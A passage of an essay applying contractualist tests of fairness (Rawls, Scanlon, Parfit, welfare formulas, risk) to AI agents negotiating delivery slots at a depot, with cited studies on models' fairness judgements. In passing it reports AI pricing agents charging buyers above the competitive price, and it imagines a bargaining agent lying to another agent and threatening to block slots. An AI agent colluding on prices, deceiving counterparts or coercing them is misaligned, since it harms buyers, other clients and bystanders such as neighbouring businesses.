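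A tester can easily use Neuman's method for the depot. The tester describes C's client as a family bakery in one run and a multinational in the next, keeps the payoffs the same, and reverses the order of the columns. If the choice changes, the model is responding to something the veil should have hidden.

Even a model that passed would lack the reason Rawls's parties have to choose carefully, which is that they will have to live in one of the positions afterwards. A model will never be C's client, so its choice is closer to the verdict of a disinterested onlooker, like Adam Smith's impartial spectator, than to the choice of a party to a contract. Having no identity keeps the model from favouring A's client, but it gives the model no reason to prefer Option 3 to Option 1, or the reverse, and this was the question that divided Rawls and Harsanyi. Neuman wants models only to advise, because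 a recommendation from a model can't make a distribution legitimate. He also says that an agent with lasting goals and a role in an organisation may become an interested party. A veil for such a chooser would also have to hide whether it was human or artificial.

### Equal voice instead of a veil

Another way to make the procedure fair is to let everyone know who they are and give them equal influence. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) apply Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice in this way in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. In their version, each pick gives every agent a reward, which may differ between agents. The system's policy is the probability it assigns to each option.

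A policy is procedurally fair, on their definition, if one can divide its probability among the agents so that:

- each of the N agents controls an equal share, 1/N;
- each agent's share goes only to its favourite option, or is split among its favourites if several tie;
- the shares together add up to the policy.

Suppose two agents get a reward of 1 from the first option and 0 from the second, and a third agent gets the reverse. The fair policy picks the first option two-thirds of the time. A policy that maximises the total reward would always pick the first, and one that equalises the rewards would pick each half the time. The half-and-half policy scores 5/6 for equal voice, because only 5/6 of the probability can be credited to agents backing their favourites. With N agents, a policy that scores 1 guarantees each agent at least 1/N of the highest expected reward it could get under any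 policy.

The agents' favourite options are unknown at first, so the algorithm has to learn them. It tries every option once and keeps an estimate of each agent's average reward from each option, with a margin of error that shrinks as the data grow. Any option that could still be an agent's best stays on that agent's list of possible favourites. For each agent, the algorithm adds up the probability that a policy gives to the options on that agent's list, and it chooses the policy with the largest product of these sums. It also picks an option at random from time to time, but less and less often, to keep learning about all of them. Caiata and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which some list is wrong grows more slowly than the total number of rounds. Learning takes much longer when an agent's best two options are almost equally good.

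They compared policies on 7,776 artificial problems with two to ten agents, assuming the rewards were already known. Each score has a maximum of 1.

| What the policy maximises | Equal voice | Equality | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Total welfare | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Lowest payoff (maximin) | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Product of payoffs | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
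| Equality | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Equal voice caused only small losses on average. In a test with the real rankings of 50 online workers, it reached 90% of the highest possible total, while a policy that maximised the total scored only 0.38 for equal voice. Caiata and colleagues say their policy strikes the best balance, but it scores 1.00 in the first column by construction, and someone who doesn't value equal voice for its own sake would see only the small losses in the other two columns.

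Individual cases can be much worse than the averages. In one of the paper's own examples, the first agent gets 1 from the first option and 0.99 from the second, while the second agent gets 0 and 1. Always picking the second option gives the agents 0.99 and 1. Equal voice picks each option half the time, which raises the first agent's average to 0.995 and halves the second agent's. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they think representation has a value that a good second choice can't replace. They cite research on people who left traffic court angry after winning, because the judge had never heard their argument. That research supports giving the clients a voice, but it's a much weaker reason to give one to the agents themselves, since nothing suggests that a delivery agent minds being ignored.

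At the depot, A's client does best under Option 1, B's under Option 2 and C's under Option 3, so equal voice would use each timetable one week in three. The clients would average 58.7, 40.3 and 25.3 respectively. B's and C's clients would both do better if the depot used Option 2 every week. If Option 4 is on the list, A's client will choose it instead of Option 1 for its third of the weeks, and C's client will get 5 in those weeks, because equal voice counts favourites and ignores how badly everyone else does under an option.

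D has no vote unless the tester gives it one. If the tester does so but leaves Option 4 off the list, the algorithm would use Options 1 and 3 for three weeks in eight each, because D likes them equally, and Option 2 for one week in four. The vans would still block D's door in the Option 2 weeks, because an equal vote lets D influence how often the harm happens but doesn't let D refuse it.

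## Testing for reasonable rejection

Under Scanlon's test, D can refuse. One person's objection can defeat a principle that benefits everyone else, as long as there is an alternative that nobody has an equally strong objection to. But A's client can also object to any timetable that gives it less than 90, so the tester has to work out whose objection is stronger.

Scanlon stated his formula in a 1982 essay, *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, and kept it almost unchanged in *What We Owe to Each Other*. The formula makes an act wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as terms for a general agreement that is informed and unforced. An agreement isn't informed if it rests on false beliefs about what the act will do, even if people had good grounds for those beliefs. It is forced if someone gives in because of a weak bargaining position, for example because the others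 can hold out longer. C accepted 12 a week because the alternative was 10, so its acceptance doesn't count for much here.

The formula uses reasonable rejection rather than reasonable acceptance because some people are unusually self-sacrificing. They might reasonably accept a principle that imposes a severe hardship on them for the good of others, but they could just as reasonably reject it, and that is enough to put the principle in doubt. An agent instructed to take anything above 10 resembles such a person, since it accepts terms that its client could reasonably refuse.

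### Reasonable and rational

If A's threat to block slots would get its client 120 a week, making the threat is rational but not reasonable. *A Unified Moral Terrain* (Everson 2007) quotes Scanlon's explanation of the difference, which is that people thinking about right and wrong are looking for principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. Someone with that aim wouldn't reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden somebody else much more, but a self-interested bargainer would.

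Scanlon considered stating his view in terms of rationality but decided against it, because morality would then be a matter of strategically finding terms that everybody accepts because everybody does better under them. The mutual-advantage test is roughly a search for such terms. Often none exist and somebody has to lose. At the depot, no option gives A's client 90 and C's client 30, so at least one of them has to accept less than it could have had.

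The real parties need not share the aim of finding terms that everyone could live with. Only the parties to the imagined agreement are assumed to have it, and people who reason this way are looking for principles to apply in a world where many others don't care about justifying themselves. Even if A's agent cares only about its client's payoff, the tester can still ask what the client could say to people who wanted such terms. Being stubborn gives the client's objections no extra weight.

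### From the formula to a procedure

The formula applies to principles, so the tester starts by naming one that permits the deal. "Each client gets whatever its agent can bargain for" permits Option 1, but it is easy to reject because it also permits Option 4 whenever A can make a threat work. Only one principle that permits the deal has to withstand reasonable rejection, so it makes sense to pick the one that looks hardest to reject. The principle has to cover anyone in the same position, which rules out one that awards the best slots to A's client.

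| Principle | Result |
|---|---|
| Slots go where they are worth most, as long as no client falls below its no-agreement point | Option 1 |
| Slots go where they are worth most once every client has at least 20 | Option 2 |
| Slots go so that the worst-off person affected does as well as possible | Option 3 |

Next the tester lists the standpoints each principle creates, which are the positions anyone might occupy under it, described without naming the occupant. Under the principle behind Option 1, these include a client whose loads are worth a lot per slot, a client whose loads are worth little, and a neighbour whose door is on the vans' route. A standpoint covers the whole life someone would lead under the principle, so one bad week matters less than being the low-value client every week.

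The tester then collects the objections that people in each standpoint would have. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) want to build the test into home assistants and robots, so *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* states Scanlon's limits on these objections clearly. The objections must be personal, individual and generic.

- A personal objection is about what a principle does to someone. "The street will be uglier" doesn't qualify by itself, but "I will breathe the fumes" does.
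- An individual objection is one that a single person raises on their own behalf, so B's and C's clients can't pool theirs.
- A generic objection is one that anybody in that standpoint would have. D can complain that vans block the door, but not that its owner dislikes the colour of A's vans.

The requirement that objections be individual is hard to apply when a client is a company. If A's client has thousands of shareholders, a loss of 40 a week may cost each of them almost nothing, while the owner of a small bakery may bear all of C's loss. The figures below count each client as one person, which favours A's client if it is a large firm.

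Finally, the tester does the same for the alternatives and compares the strongest objection to each principle. Each of these is a complaint, meaning one individual's objection to an option, with a strength that the tester can weigh against that of another individual's complaint.

### Objections that don't appear in the payoffs

C's client could have a good complaint even if its payoff were fine. Suppose A's agent won the morning slots by falsely telling C that the depot was about to close its afternoon bays. Even if C would have ended up with the same slots anyway, anyone in its position has reason to reject a principle that allows such lies, because under it they could not rely on anything another agent told them.

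People can also object to being singled out, or to somebody else's exemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lawn that survives as long as nine people in ten keep off it. If the rule lets a privileged racial minority walk on the grass, the others can object, even if they would gain nothing from their preferred rule because it keeps everybody off. Likewise, if A's vans could ignore the ten-minute limit on unused bookings because A's client helped to found the depot, B's and C's clients could object even if they had lost no slots as a result.

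Having no say in what happens to you is a separate ground for rejecting a principle. Scanlon describes a city that has to remove hazardous waste and warns residents to stay indoors. One resident ignores the warnings, climbs the barriers to see what is going on and damages her lungs. Scanlon doesn't think the city wronged her, because people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their choices, and the city had done enough to make that possible. Critics reply that the chance to choose only made this resident worse off, and that removing the waste in secret might injure fewer people. But anyone injured by a secret removal would have had no chance to protect themselves, which seems a serious complaint in itself.

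At the depot, the tester should therefore find out what the agents told D. If they published the timetable a month ahead and D could easily have moved its busiest hour, D's complaint about Option 2 would be weaker. If the vans arrived without notice, D could object both to the lost trade and to having had no chance to avoid it.

### Why the tester doesn't add complaints together

An accident in a television station's transmitter room has left Jones in severe pain, and his rescuers can free him only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks they should interrupt it. Jones's complaint is much stronger than any one viewer's, and no viewer can cite the combined enjoyment of the others, since nobody experiences that total. A utilitarian who adds up the enjoyment would have to leave Jones there if the audience were large enough.

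The ban on adding up complaints is hard to accept when the harms are closer in size. If a doctor can save one person from death or a million people from paralysis, the person who would die has the strongest single complaint. Scanlon suggests that harms fall into broad categories of seriousness, so paralysis and death might count as roughly equal, and the number of people could then break the tie. Suppose a lifeguard can reach one rock with five stranded swimmers or another with one. If the lifeguard tosses a coin, each of the five can object that their presence makes no difference to the decision. This is an individual objection, but it seems to make the number of people matter again.

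In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit thinks Scanlon should drop his ban on adding together different people's complaints. He imagines that Jack and a million other people will die at 30 without treatment. Doctors can either let Jack live to 70 or let everyone live to 35. Letting everyone live to 35 would deprive Jack of 35 years, while letting Jack live to 70 would deprive each of the others of 5, so the ban favours Jack. Parfit calls this conclusion clearly false. He thinks utilitarians go wrong by ignoring how benefits are distributed, not by counting people, and that Scanlon could avoid their mistake by giving more weight to the complaints of the worse off. Some contractualists accept that the doctors should favour Jack, because they think that under a theory that adds complaints, principles may no longer be justifiable to each person.

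The ban makes little difference with three clients and a shop, but it matters a great deal when agents set prices. When Fish and colleagues ran the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, buyers paid 1.79, while the competitive price was 1.47. A buyer of one item loses 0.32, while returning to competitive prices would cost each firm 4.9 a round. If we compare one buyer with one firm, the firm seems to have the stronger complaint.

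The tester can avoid this result and still keep the ban, because Scanlon forbids only adding across different people. A principle that lets sellers leave pricing to such agents would cost the same buyer a little on nearly every purchase for life, and the tester can add those losses together. The firm's 4.9 also has to be divided among its owners. Whether the buyer then has the stronger complaint depends on how many markets work this way, which nobody knows yet.

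### Measuring a complaint

The simplest measure is how much a person loses compared with their best alternative. Leaving Option 4 aside for now, the best payoffs are 90 for A's client, 45 for B's, 34 for C's and 20 for D.

complaint = best payoff available − payoff under the option

| Loss | A | B | C | D | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 5 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Option 2 | 40 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 40 |
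| Option 3 | 54 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 54 |

The option whose largest complaint is smallest wins, so Option 1 passes and D makes no difference. But A's client still has 50 a week after losing 40, while C's client has only 12 after losing 22. Dividing each loss by what the client has left accounts for this.

| Loss ÷ payoff | A | B | C | D | Largest without D | Largest with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
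| Option 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 1.83 | 0 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Option 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.13 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| Option 3 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Option 2 now wins if only the clients' complaints count, and Option 3 wins if D's count too. The same payoffs therefore support any of the three timetables, depending on how the tester measures complaints and whose complaints count.

Scanlon's 1982 essay describes what makes a complaint strong, though it gives no formula. He imagines a principle that yields the highest average welfare but leaves a few people, the Losers, extremely badly off, and an alternative under which nobody does nearly so badly. The Losers' complaint is stronger the worse their position is and the more they would gain from the change. It is weaker the smaller that gain is compared with what others would have to give up. Being the worst off doesn't settle the matter by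 itself, so Scanlon's test isn't maximin.

The divided loss fits this passage better than the raw loss, because it increases as a person's position gets worse. But it exaggerates small losses near zero. Someone who ends up with 1 and could have had 4 has a complaint of 3.00, as strong as D's, and someone left with nothing has an infinite one. The divided loss also depends on what the payoffs leave out. If every client and D had another 100 a week from other business, the largest complaints would be 0.20 under Option 1, 0.27 under Option 2 and 0.40 under Option 3, and Option 1 would win again.

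Voorhoeve, in *Should Losses Count*, noted that nobody had said how to combine a person's loss with their level of welfare, and proposed a method. The tester converts each payoff into its moral value, which rises more slowly as a person gets better off, and measures a person's complaint as their loss in moral value. Voorhoeve illustrates this with square roots. In his example, a council can either give Ann a sea view, which raises her welfare from 49 to 79, or improve the park where Bob walks his dog, which keeps him at 52 instead of 48. Ann's complaint is 1.9 and Bob's is 0.3, so Ann gets the view. If Bob's welfare were 4 with the improved park and 0 without it, his complaint would be 2 and the council would improve the park.

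With square roots, the largest complaints at the depot are 2.37 under Option 1, 2.42 under Option 2 and 3.49 under Option 3, so Option 1 narrowly wins. With logarithms, the ranking is the same as when we divide each loss by what remains, because both measures rise with the ratio of the best payoff to the actual one. The raw loss and the divided loss are therefore more similar than they look, and differ in how much extra weight they give a unit when someone has little.

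To answer that question, the tester has to find out how much 12 a week matters to C's client and how much 5 a week matters to D, which arithmetic can't show. If D's shop would close, its complaint is probably the strongest on any reading of Scanlon, and the raw loss of 15 is misleading. If C's client is a multinational that uses the depot twice a month, the 1.83 is misleading in the other direction.

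### Options that change the result

Putting Option 4 back on the list gives A's client a best alternative of 120. Under the divided measure, with D included, the largest complaint is 1.83 under Option 1, 3.00 under Option 2, 2.33 under Option 3 and 5.80 under Option 4. Option 1 now wins instead of Option 3, although the only change is that the worst option was added.

One remedy is to deny that A's client can complain about not getting 120. Scanlon distinguishes what a person would rationally want from the legitimate interests that others have to take into account. A's client could get 120 only if C's client got 5, so a tester might exclude Option 4 before measuring anything. This is sensible, but it requires the tester to make a moral judgement before doing the arithmetic.

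Another remedy is to compare the options two at a time. Option 3 then beats each of the others, whether or not Option 4 is available. But Voorhoeve discusses a case where this method goes round in a circle. These are the moral values of three distributions, here called X, Y and Z:

| | Ann | Bob | Charlize |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 6 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Z | 4.5 | 7 | 7 |

Between X and Y, the larger complaint is Bob's 2.5 against X, so Y wins. Between Y and Z, it is Charlize's 2 against Y, so Z wins. Between X and Z, it is Ann's 3.5 against Z, so X wins. Voorhoeve doesn't think this is irrational, because a person's loss under X depends on whether the alternative is Y or Z. But it means the tester has to compare all the options at once instead of eliminating them one by one, so it matters a great deal which options are on the list.

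Voorhoeve rejects loss-based complaints for a different reason. Nine hundred people around a circular island have a disease that gets steadily worse until it is treated. The first road would get medicine to them in order on days 1 to 900. The second would get it to the 900th person on day 2 and to everyone else two days later than the first road would, on days 3 to 901. The 900th person loses 898 days if the first road is taken, and nobody loses more than two if the second is, so minimising the largest complaint favours the second. But the second road makes treatment one day later at every place in the queue, and the longest wait rises from 900 days to 901.

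This is a strong objection when people's places in a queue are a matter of luck, as they may be when vans wait for a bay. A contractualist could answer that complaints belong to standpoints rather than to named people. Someone will be at the back of the queue whichever route the medicine takes, and whoever is there does slightly worse under the second route. This answer fits Scanlon's requirement that reasons be generic, but it drops the comparison between what a person has and what the same person could have had. Voorhoeve thinks contractualists may have to accept that loss. At the depot, they would then consider only how well each position does, which strengthens the case for Option 3.

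### Burdens that might never happen

When a deal exposes people to risk, the strength of a complaint depends on when the tester measures it. Jussi Suikkanen explains two approaches in an introductory chapter on contractualism. On the *ex post* view, people object to what actually happened to them, however unlikely it was. On the *ex ante* view, they object beforehand to the burdens they might bear, discounting each by how unlikely it is.

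Scanlon's example favours the *ex post* view. Suppose a health policy forces a few people, chosen at random, to undergo painful and dangerous experiments that benefit everybody else. If each person has a 0.999 chance of gaining 100 and a 0.001 chance of losing 1,000, the policy has an expected value of 98.9 for everyone, so nobody can complain beforehand, but those who undergo the experiments surely can complain afterwards.

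The philosopher Johann Frick describes a case that counts against the *ex post* view. A virus will kill a million children, and there is time to make only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 0.999 chance of full health and a 0.001 chance of death, so about a thousand will die. The *ex post* view requires the first vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg, but most people would want the second for their own child.

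Suppose the agents at the depot overbook the bays, so that each client gains 3 a week but loses 500 in about one week in a thousand. The *ex ante* view seems right here, because the same clients get the gains and bear the risk. If D bore the risk and got none of the gain, D could reject the rule on either view, provided the clients had an alternative that cost them little.

### Whether the test is circular

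If people could reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, the tester would have to know which acts are wrong before starting, and so would not need the test. The same problem arises if people can reject a principle as unfair.

Contractualists reply that people can't use wrongness itself as a reason in the test, because it doesn't happen to anyone. The tester reaches a verdict of wrongness by comparing reasons such as losing trade, being lied to or being passed over because of one's race. This removes the strict circle, but the tester still has to judge how strong each reason is. Scanlon admitted in 1982 that critics could accuse him of failing to explain "reasonable", on which everything else depends. He replied that he was trying to describe the idea clearly and show how other parts of morality fit around it. In the later book he also denied that any algorithm could settle in advance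 how a principle would fare in the test.

This is a serious limitation for a tester, as the three verdicts at the depot show, but the test still excludes a good deal. A's client can't appeal to its power to block slots, the shareholders can't pool their losses, and a principle doesn't pass merely because nobody complained. If two testers still disagree, it will probably be about how bad it is to be left with 12 a week, which they can investigate.

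Parfit argued that the formula is also empty in a different way if "wrong" just means "forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject", because it is then true by definition. He thought Scanlon should claim instead that being forbidden in this way makes an act unjustifiable to others and blameworthy. Scanlon has since written that he should not have described his theory as an account of what wrongness is, and that the rest of the theory doesn't depend on that description.

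### Two people and one life vest

Two people are in the water after a shipwreck, with one life vest between them. If a principle allows either of them to take the vest by force, whoever loses the struggle will drown and seems able to reject the principle. If a principle forbids force, it seems to require both to let themselves drown, and either could reject that too. Yet taking the vest by force has to be either permitted or forbidden.

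Scanlon thinks that no burden, not even death, is so heavy that a person can reject every principle that imposes it, whatever the alternatives would do to other people. If death were such a burden, then in a case where only one of two people can survive, one of them could reject any principle proposed. He suggests that neither person could reasonably reject a principle that lets everyone struggle for their own survival, because it treats both people's claims alike.

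A fight treats the claims alike only if the two people are about equally strong. Suppose B's client and C's client will each go out of business without the depot's one refrigerated bay on the night before a holiday. Letting the agents race to book it would resemble Scanlon's solution, but an agent that books in a millisecond would always beat one that takes a second. Drawing lots would give each client the same chance, and it's hard to see how the loser could reasonably reject that in favour of a race.

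The philosopher Thomas Nagel raised the same worry about the world as a whole. The rich may reasonably reject a principle that requires them to give a great deal, and people who are starving may reasonably reject one that requires less, so perhaps every principle can be reasonably rejected. Scanlon's partial answer is a principle of rescue, on which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when doing so would take only a slight or moderate sacrifice. A's client would find it hard to reject this principle if giving up a few slots could keep D's shop open.

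Adams (2001) raises a problem that would remain even without desperate cases. If two complete sets of principles are both reasonable, and adopting one means rejecting the other, then people can reasonably reject each of them. Scanlon (1982) had already accepted that many different sets might pass the test, and left the choice between them to convention. For example, people need some rule about keeping agreements, and once one acceptable version is in force, breaking it is wrong. So if two rotas at the depot are equally hard to reject and the clients have been using one of them, C's client can object when another agent ignores it, even though the client would have had no complaint if they had started with the other.

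## Comparing the verdicts with Pareto efficiency and total welfare

The three contract tests give several verdicts on the depot, because each test involves choices that the payoffs don't settle. The table compares these verdicts with Pareto efficiency and total welfare by listing the options each standard accepts.

| Standard | Three clients only | With D |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
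| Total welfare | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual advantage: every party gains | 1, 2, 3 | D doesn't count |
| Mutual advantage: Nash product or relative concession | 2 | D doesn't count |
| Veil: highest average | 1 | 1 |
| Veil: maximin | 3 | 3 |
| Veil: highest average with a minimum of 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Rejection: smallest loss | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection: smallest loss relative to payoff | 2 | 3 |

(The two rejection rows leave Option 4 off the list, because including it changes the results.)

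The contract tests reject some Pareto-efficient deals. Pareto efficiency is the only standard in the table that Option 4 passes, and each of the other three options loses under at least one contract test. But Option 1, which has the highest total welfare, still wins behind the veil if the chooser maximises the average, and it wins the rejection test if the tester compares raw losses.

None of these tests would choose a deal over one that makes everybody better off, because the better deal has the higher average, the higher minimum, the larger Nash product and the smaller losses. This holds only when the payoffs are certain and nothing except payoffs matters.

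### From the sum to the worst-off

Much of the disagreement in the table is about how much extra weight a unit should get when it goes to someone who has little. Moore and colleagues describe a family of formulas, which they take from Hervé Moulin, with a single parameter α for this weight. If u is a person's payoff, the formula is:

W = [sum of u^(1 − α)] / (1 − α), when α is not 1

W = sum of log u, when α is 1

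The best option is the one with the largest W. When α is 0, W is total welfare. When α is 1, W is the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, so the option with the largest W also has the largest product of payoffs. As α grows without limit, the formula approaches maximin. If one person has half another's payoff, a unit for the first counts 2^α times as much as a unit for the second, so it counts the same when α is 0, twice as much when α is 1 and four times as much when α is 2.

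If only the three clients count, Option 1 has the largest W until α reaches about 0.51, Option 2 does from there until α is about 7.1, and Option 3 does after that. When one client has half the payoff of another, an α of 0.51 makes an extra unit count about 1.4 times as much for the client with less, and an α of 7.1 makes it count over 130 times as much. Option 2 therefore has the largest W for almost any moderate concern about inequality.

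If D counts too, Option 2 never comes first. Option 1 wins up to about 0.98 and Option 3 wins from there on, so the Nash product counted from zero now selects Option 3, by 881,280 to 864,000. Whether the tester counts D can therefore matter more than the choice of formula. (The mutual-advantage test multiplies gains over the no-agreement point instead of whole payoffs. With three clients, Option 2 wins both ways.)

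Moore and colleagues wanted to know how often the choice of formula matters and which formula people prefer. They generated scenarios in which a health department chooses among three proposals that affect three groups of equal size. When each group's benefit could be only 1, 51 or 101, the sum and the product gave different best proposals in 162 of 19,657 scenarios, or 0.8%. When benefits could take any value from 1 to 101, the results differed in about 17%. In existing data, the rate was 15% for Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of values that count for or against various actions, and 0.7% for the Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars. Moore and colleagues treat these figures as rough estimates because they depend heavily on the distribution of the numbers.

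In a typical disagreement between the sum and the product of savings, one proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and by $1 for the third, while another cuts it by $51 for everyone. The first proposal has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201. Moore and colleagues asked American participants which proposal was the best compromise and collected 216 answers under each of four conditions. Participants who saw only the numbers chose the proposal with the larger product 54% of the time and the one with the larger sum 17% of the time. With charts, the share choosing the larger product rose to between 67% and 76%, even when the only chart displayed the sum as an area.

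The percentage without charts is not very reliable. When the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 42% of those who saw just the numbers picked it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The results with charts are better evidence, but someone who prefers $51 for everyone may dislike leaving a group with almost nothing, without having anything like a product in mind. However, when Moore and colleagues ran separate comparisons in which maximin and the product disagreed, people again strongly preferred the product. A 1993 experiment by Binmore and others found it harder to push participants towards the sum than towards other solutions.

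When the sum and the product disagreed, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the option with the higher product even more often than people did. But when they agreed, in the scenarios with three possible benefits, it did better than guessing only if the prompt described how to calculate the product and left out the sum. In the scenarios with a full range of benefits, it did better than guessing whichever calculation the prompt described. Claude 3 behaved much like GPT-4, and smaller models were close to guessing. A model's preference for the option with the higher product therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it is multiplying. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the test is easy to repeat. Testers can include cases in which every sensible formula agrees, and be suspicious of a model's other answers if it gets these wrong.

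### One man's pain and many people's pleasure

In Scanlon's transmitter room case, Jones's rescuers can end his pain only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and his injury won't get worse if they wait an hour for the World Cup match to finish. A formula that gives extra weight to the badly off can lead to a different result here than a ban on adding up different people's complaints.

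Freeing Jones at once and waiting are both Pareto efficient, since waiting is worse for Jones and freeing him is worse for the viewers. Which option has the higher total welfare depends on the size of the audience. Suppose Jones's welfare is 50 if the rescuers free him now and 1 if they wait, and a viewer's is 100 with the whole match and 99 without the missing fifteen minutes. The table shows roughly how many viewers it takes for waiting to score higher under the formula.

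| α | Viewers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (total welfare) | 50 |
| 1 (product) | 390 |
| 2 | 9,700 |
| 5 | 2.4 billion |

The welfare figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. For every finite α, leaving Jones where he is comes out better if the audience is large enough. Scanlon thinks no audience is large enough to justify leaving him there, and maximin is the only formula in the family that gives this verdict however many viewers there are.

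Scanlon's case relies on readers agreeing that the rescuers shouldn't wait. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that most people would agree. He posted this during that year's tournament, perhaps not entirely seriously, but it is a reminder to testers that intuitions about the case may vary. The case is also unusual because the viewers' loss is trivial and Jones's is severe.

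Parfit's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, are harder for Scanlon. In one, a woman called Blue faces 100 days of pain and each of many other people faces 10. Doctors can spare Blue all her pain or spare all the others theirs. Helping the others produces more total welfare once there are more than ten of them, but most of us would help Blue, and the rejection test gives the same verdict. In another example, everyone including Blue faces 100 days. Doctors can spare Blue all of hers or spare everyone 10. Blue loses 90 days' relief if the doctors help everyone, whereas each of the others loses 10 if they help only her. If the tester can't add complaints, the doctors should again help Blue, even if there are a million others. Parfit calls this verdict clearly false.

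He concludes that we help Blue in the earlier example because she is so much worse off than the others, not because hers is the largest single loss. In the later example everyone starts equally well off, so she has no special claim. Maximin gives the same verdicts in both examples, since in the later one sparing everyone 10 days leaves the worst-off person with 90 days of pain instead of 100. A formula with a moderate α also gives these verdicts, unless the number of others in the earlier example is very large. A contractualist can reply that Blue's 90 days are harder to justify to her than 10 days are to any other person.

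Some contractualists accept limited aggregation, which allows the tester to add complaints together only when each is strong enough to be relevant to the competing complaint. Missing fifteen minutes of football would never count against Jones's pain. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that it would count against a tiny risk, and that it is better to spare a million people from missing part of a match than to spare one person a one-in-forty-million risk of death. In the depot case, limited aggregation would let the tester add up the small losses of several neighbours against a moderate loss to A's client, but not against the closure of D's shop.

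### A deal that everyone wants beforehand

Suppose a larger depot has 100 clients, and their agents agree on a booking rule that gives each client 5 a week. Under the rule, the depot also picks one client by lot, who loses 100. Each client has a 1-in-100 chance of losing, so each expects to gain 4, and total welfare rises by 400. Before the draw, the rule is a Pareto improvement over no deal because it improves everyone's prospects. After the draw it isn't, because the loser is 95 worse off.

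Clients with ordinary caution about risk would still accept the deal. For example, a client that started with 100 and valued every doubling of its wealth equally would accept, even though losing would leave it with 5. Behind the veil, a chooser who maximises the average accepts, while one who follows maximin refuses. The deal also passes the first step of the mutual-advantage test, since each party expects to gain. But the loser will have a strong reason to break it once the depot has drawn the lot, so the deal may not last long unless the clients pay a deposit beforehand.

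Under the rejection test, nobody has a complaint on the *ex ante* view, which judges complaints before the draw, when each client expects to gain 4. On the *ex post* view, the loser can reject the rule, because the loser loses 95 and each of the others would give up only 5 if there were no deal. Steuwer counts James, John, Kumar and Frick among the defenders of the *ex ante* view, and Otsuka, Rüger, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve among those of the *ex post* view. Scanlon explicitly favoured the *ex post* view in *What We Owe to Each Other*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and most other contractualists now prefer the *ex ante* view or some combination of the two.

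One reason for this change is that the *ex post* view seems to forbid most of ordinary life. In a city of drivers, some careful driver will eventually kill a pedestrian who has done nothing wrong. After the accident, the pedestrian's complaint is stronger than that of anyone who would have to take the train if driving were banned. Before the accident, though, the pedestrian could easily have thought the benefits of living in a city with cars worth the tiny risk.

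When the loss is money, the clients can avoid the choice between the two views. If each of the 99 winners pays 1 to the loser, the loser receives 99 and everyone ends up 4 ahead, so nobody has a complaint before or after the draw. A tester who sees a deal of this kind without compensation should ask why it was left out. If money can't make up for the loss, as with an injury to a driver, the tester has to choose a view.

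Steuwer argues that the *ex post* view treats similar risks differently. His cases involve a comet and forty million Californians, but the argument also applies to the 100 clients. Suppose each client gains 5 as before, and the losses of 100 can fall in three ways. In each case, one client loses on average, and each client's expected gain is still 4.

| How the losses fall | Chance that anyone loses | Worst-off client's loss, discounted |
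|---|---|---|
| The depot picks one client by lot | 100% | 95 |
| Each client has a separate 1-in-100 risk | 63% | 60 |
| All 100 lose together, with a chance of 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.95 |

The last column multiplies the worst-off client's net loss of 95 by the chance of that loss. Steuwer thinks *ex post* contractualists have to discount in this way when it is uncertain whether anyone will be harmed. They then reject the rule when losses fall on one client at a time but accept it when all the clients lose together, as might happen if the booking system failed. To avoid this result, they could add up the small complaints of all 100 clients, but then they would struggle to explain why Jones's rescuers can't add up the complaints of the football fans. *Ex post* contractualists often accuse their opponents of caring less about unidentified victims, and Steuwer replies that the *ex post* view has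 a similar bias.

Steuwer's own version of the *ex ante* view depends on whether the victim's identity is already fixed. Suppose the depot's software draws lots from a sequence of numbers set last month. Nobody knows which client will lose, so all 100 think they have a 1-in-100 chance of losing. But the loser is already determined, and on Steuwer's view that client has a complaint about a certain loss of 95. If a truly random process picks the loser after the clients agree, nobody has a certain loss to complain about. Frick would discount the complaints if identifying the loser were impossible or too burdensome. At the depot, identifying the loser might take only a minute, so perhaps even he would count this loss in full. A tester should therefore find out whether the system makes its draw before or after the clients agree.

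A similar mistake can make a deal look like a Pareto improvement when the parties' interests conflict. Steuwer imagines a doctor who has to give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. They have different diseases, but the doctor doesn't know who has which. If she considers only their chances, the treatment that is better for one seems better for the other too. But one will gain from her choice and the other will lose. An agent bargaining for several clients could make the same error by using average forecasts when better data would show that one client always loses.

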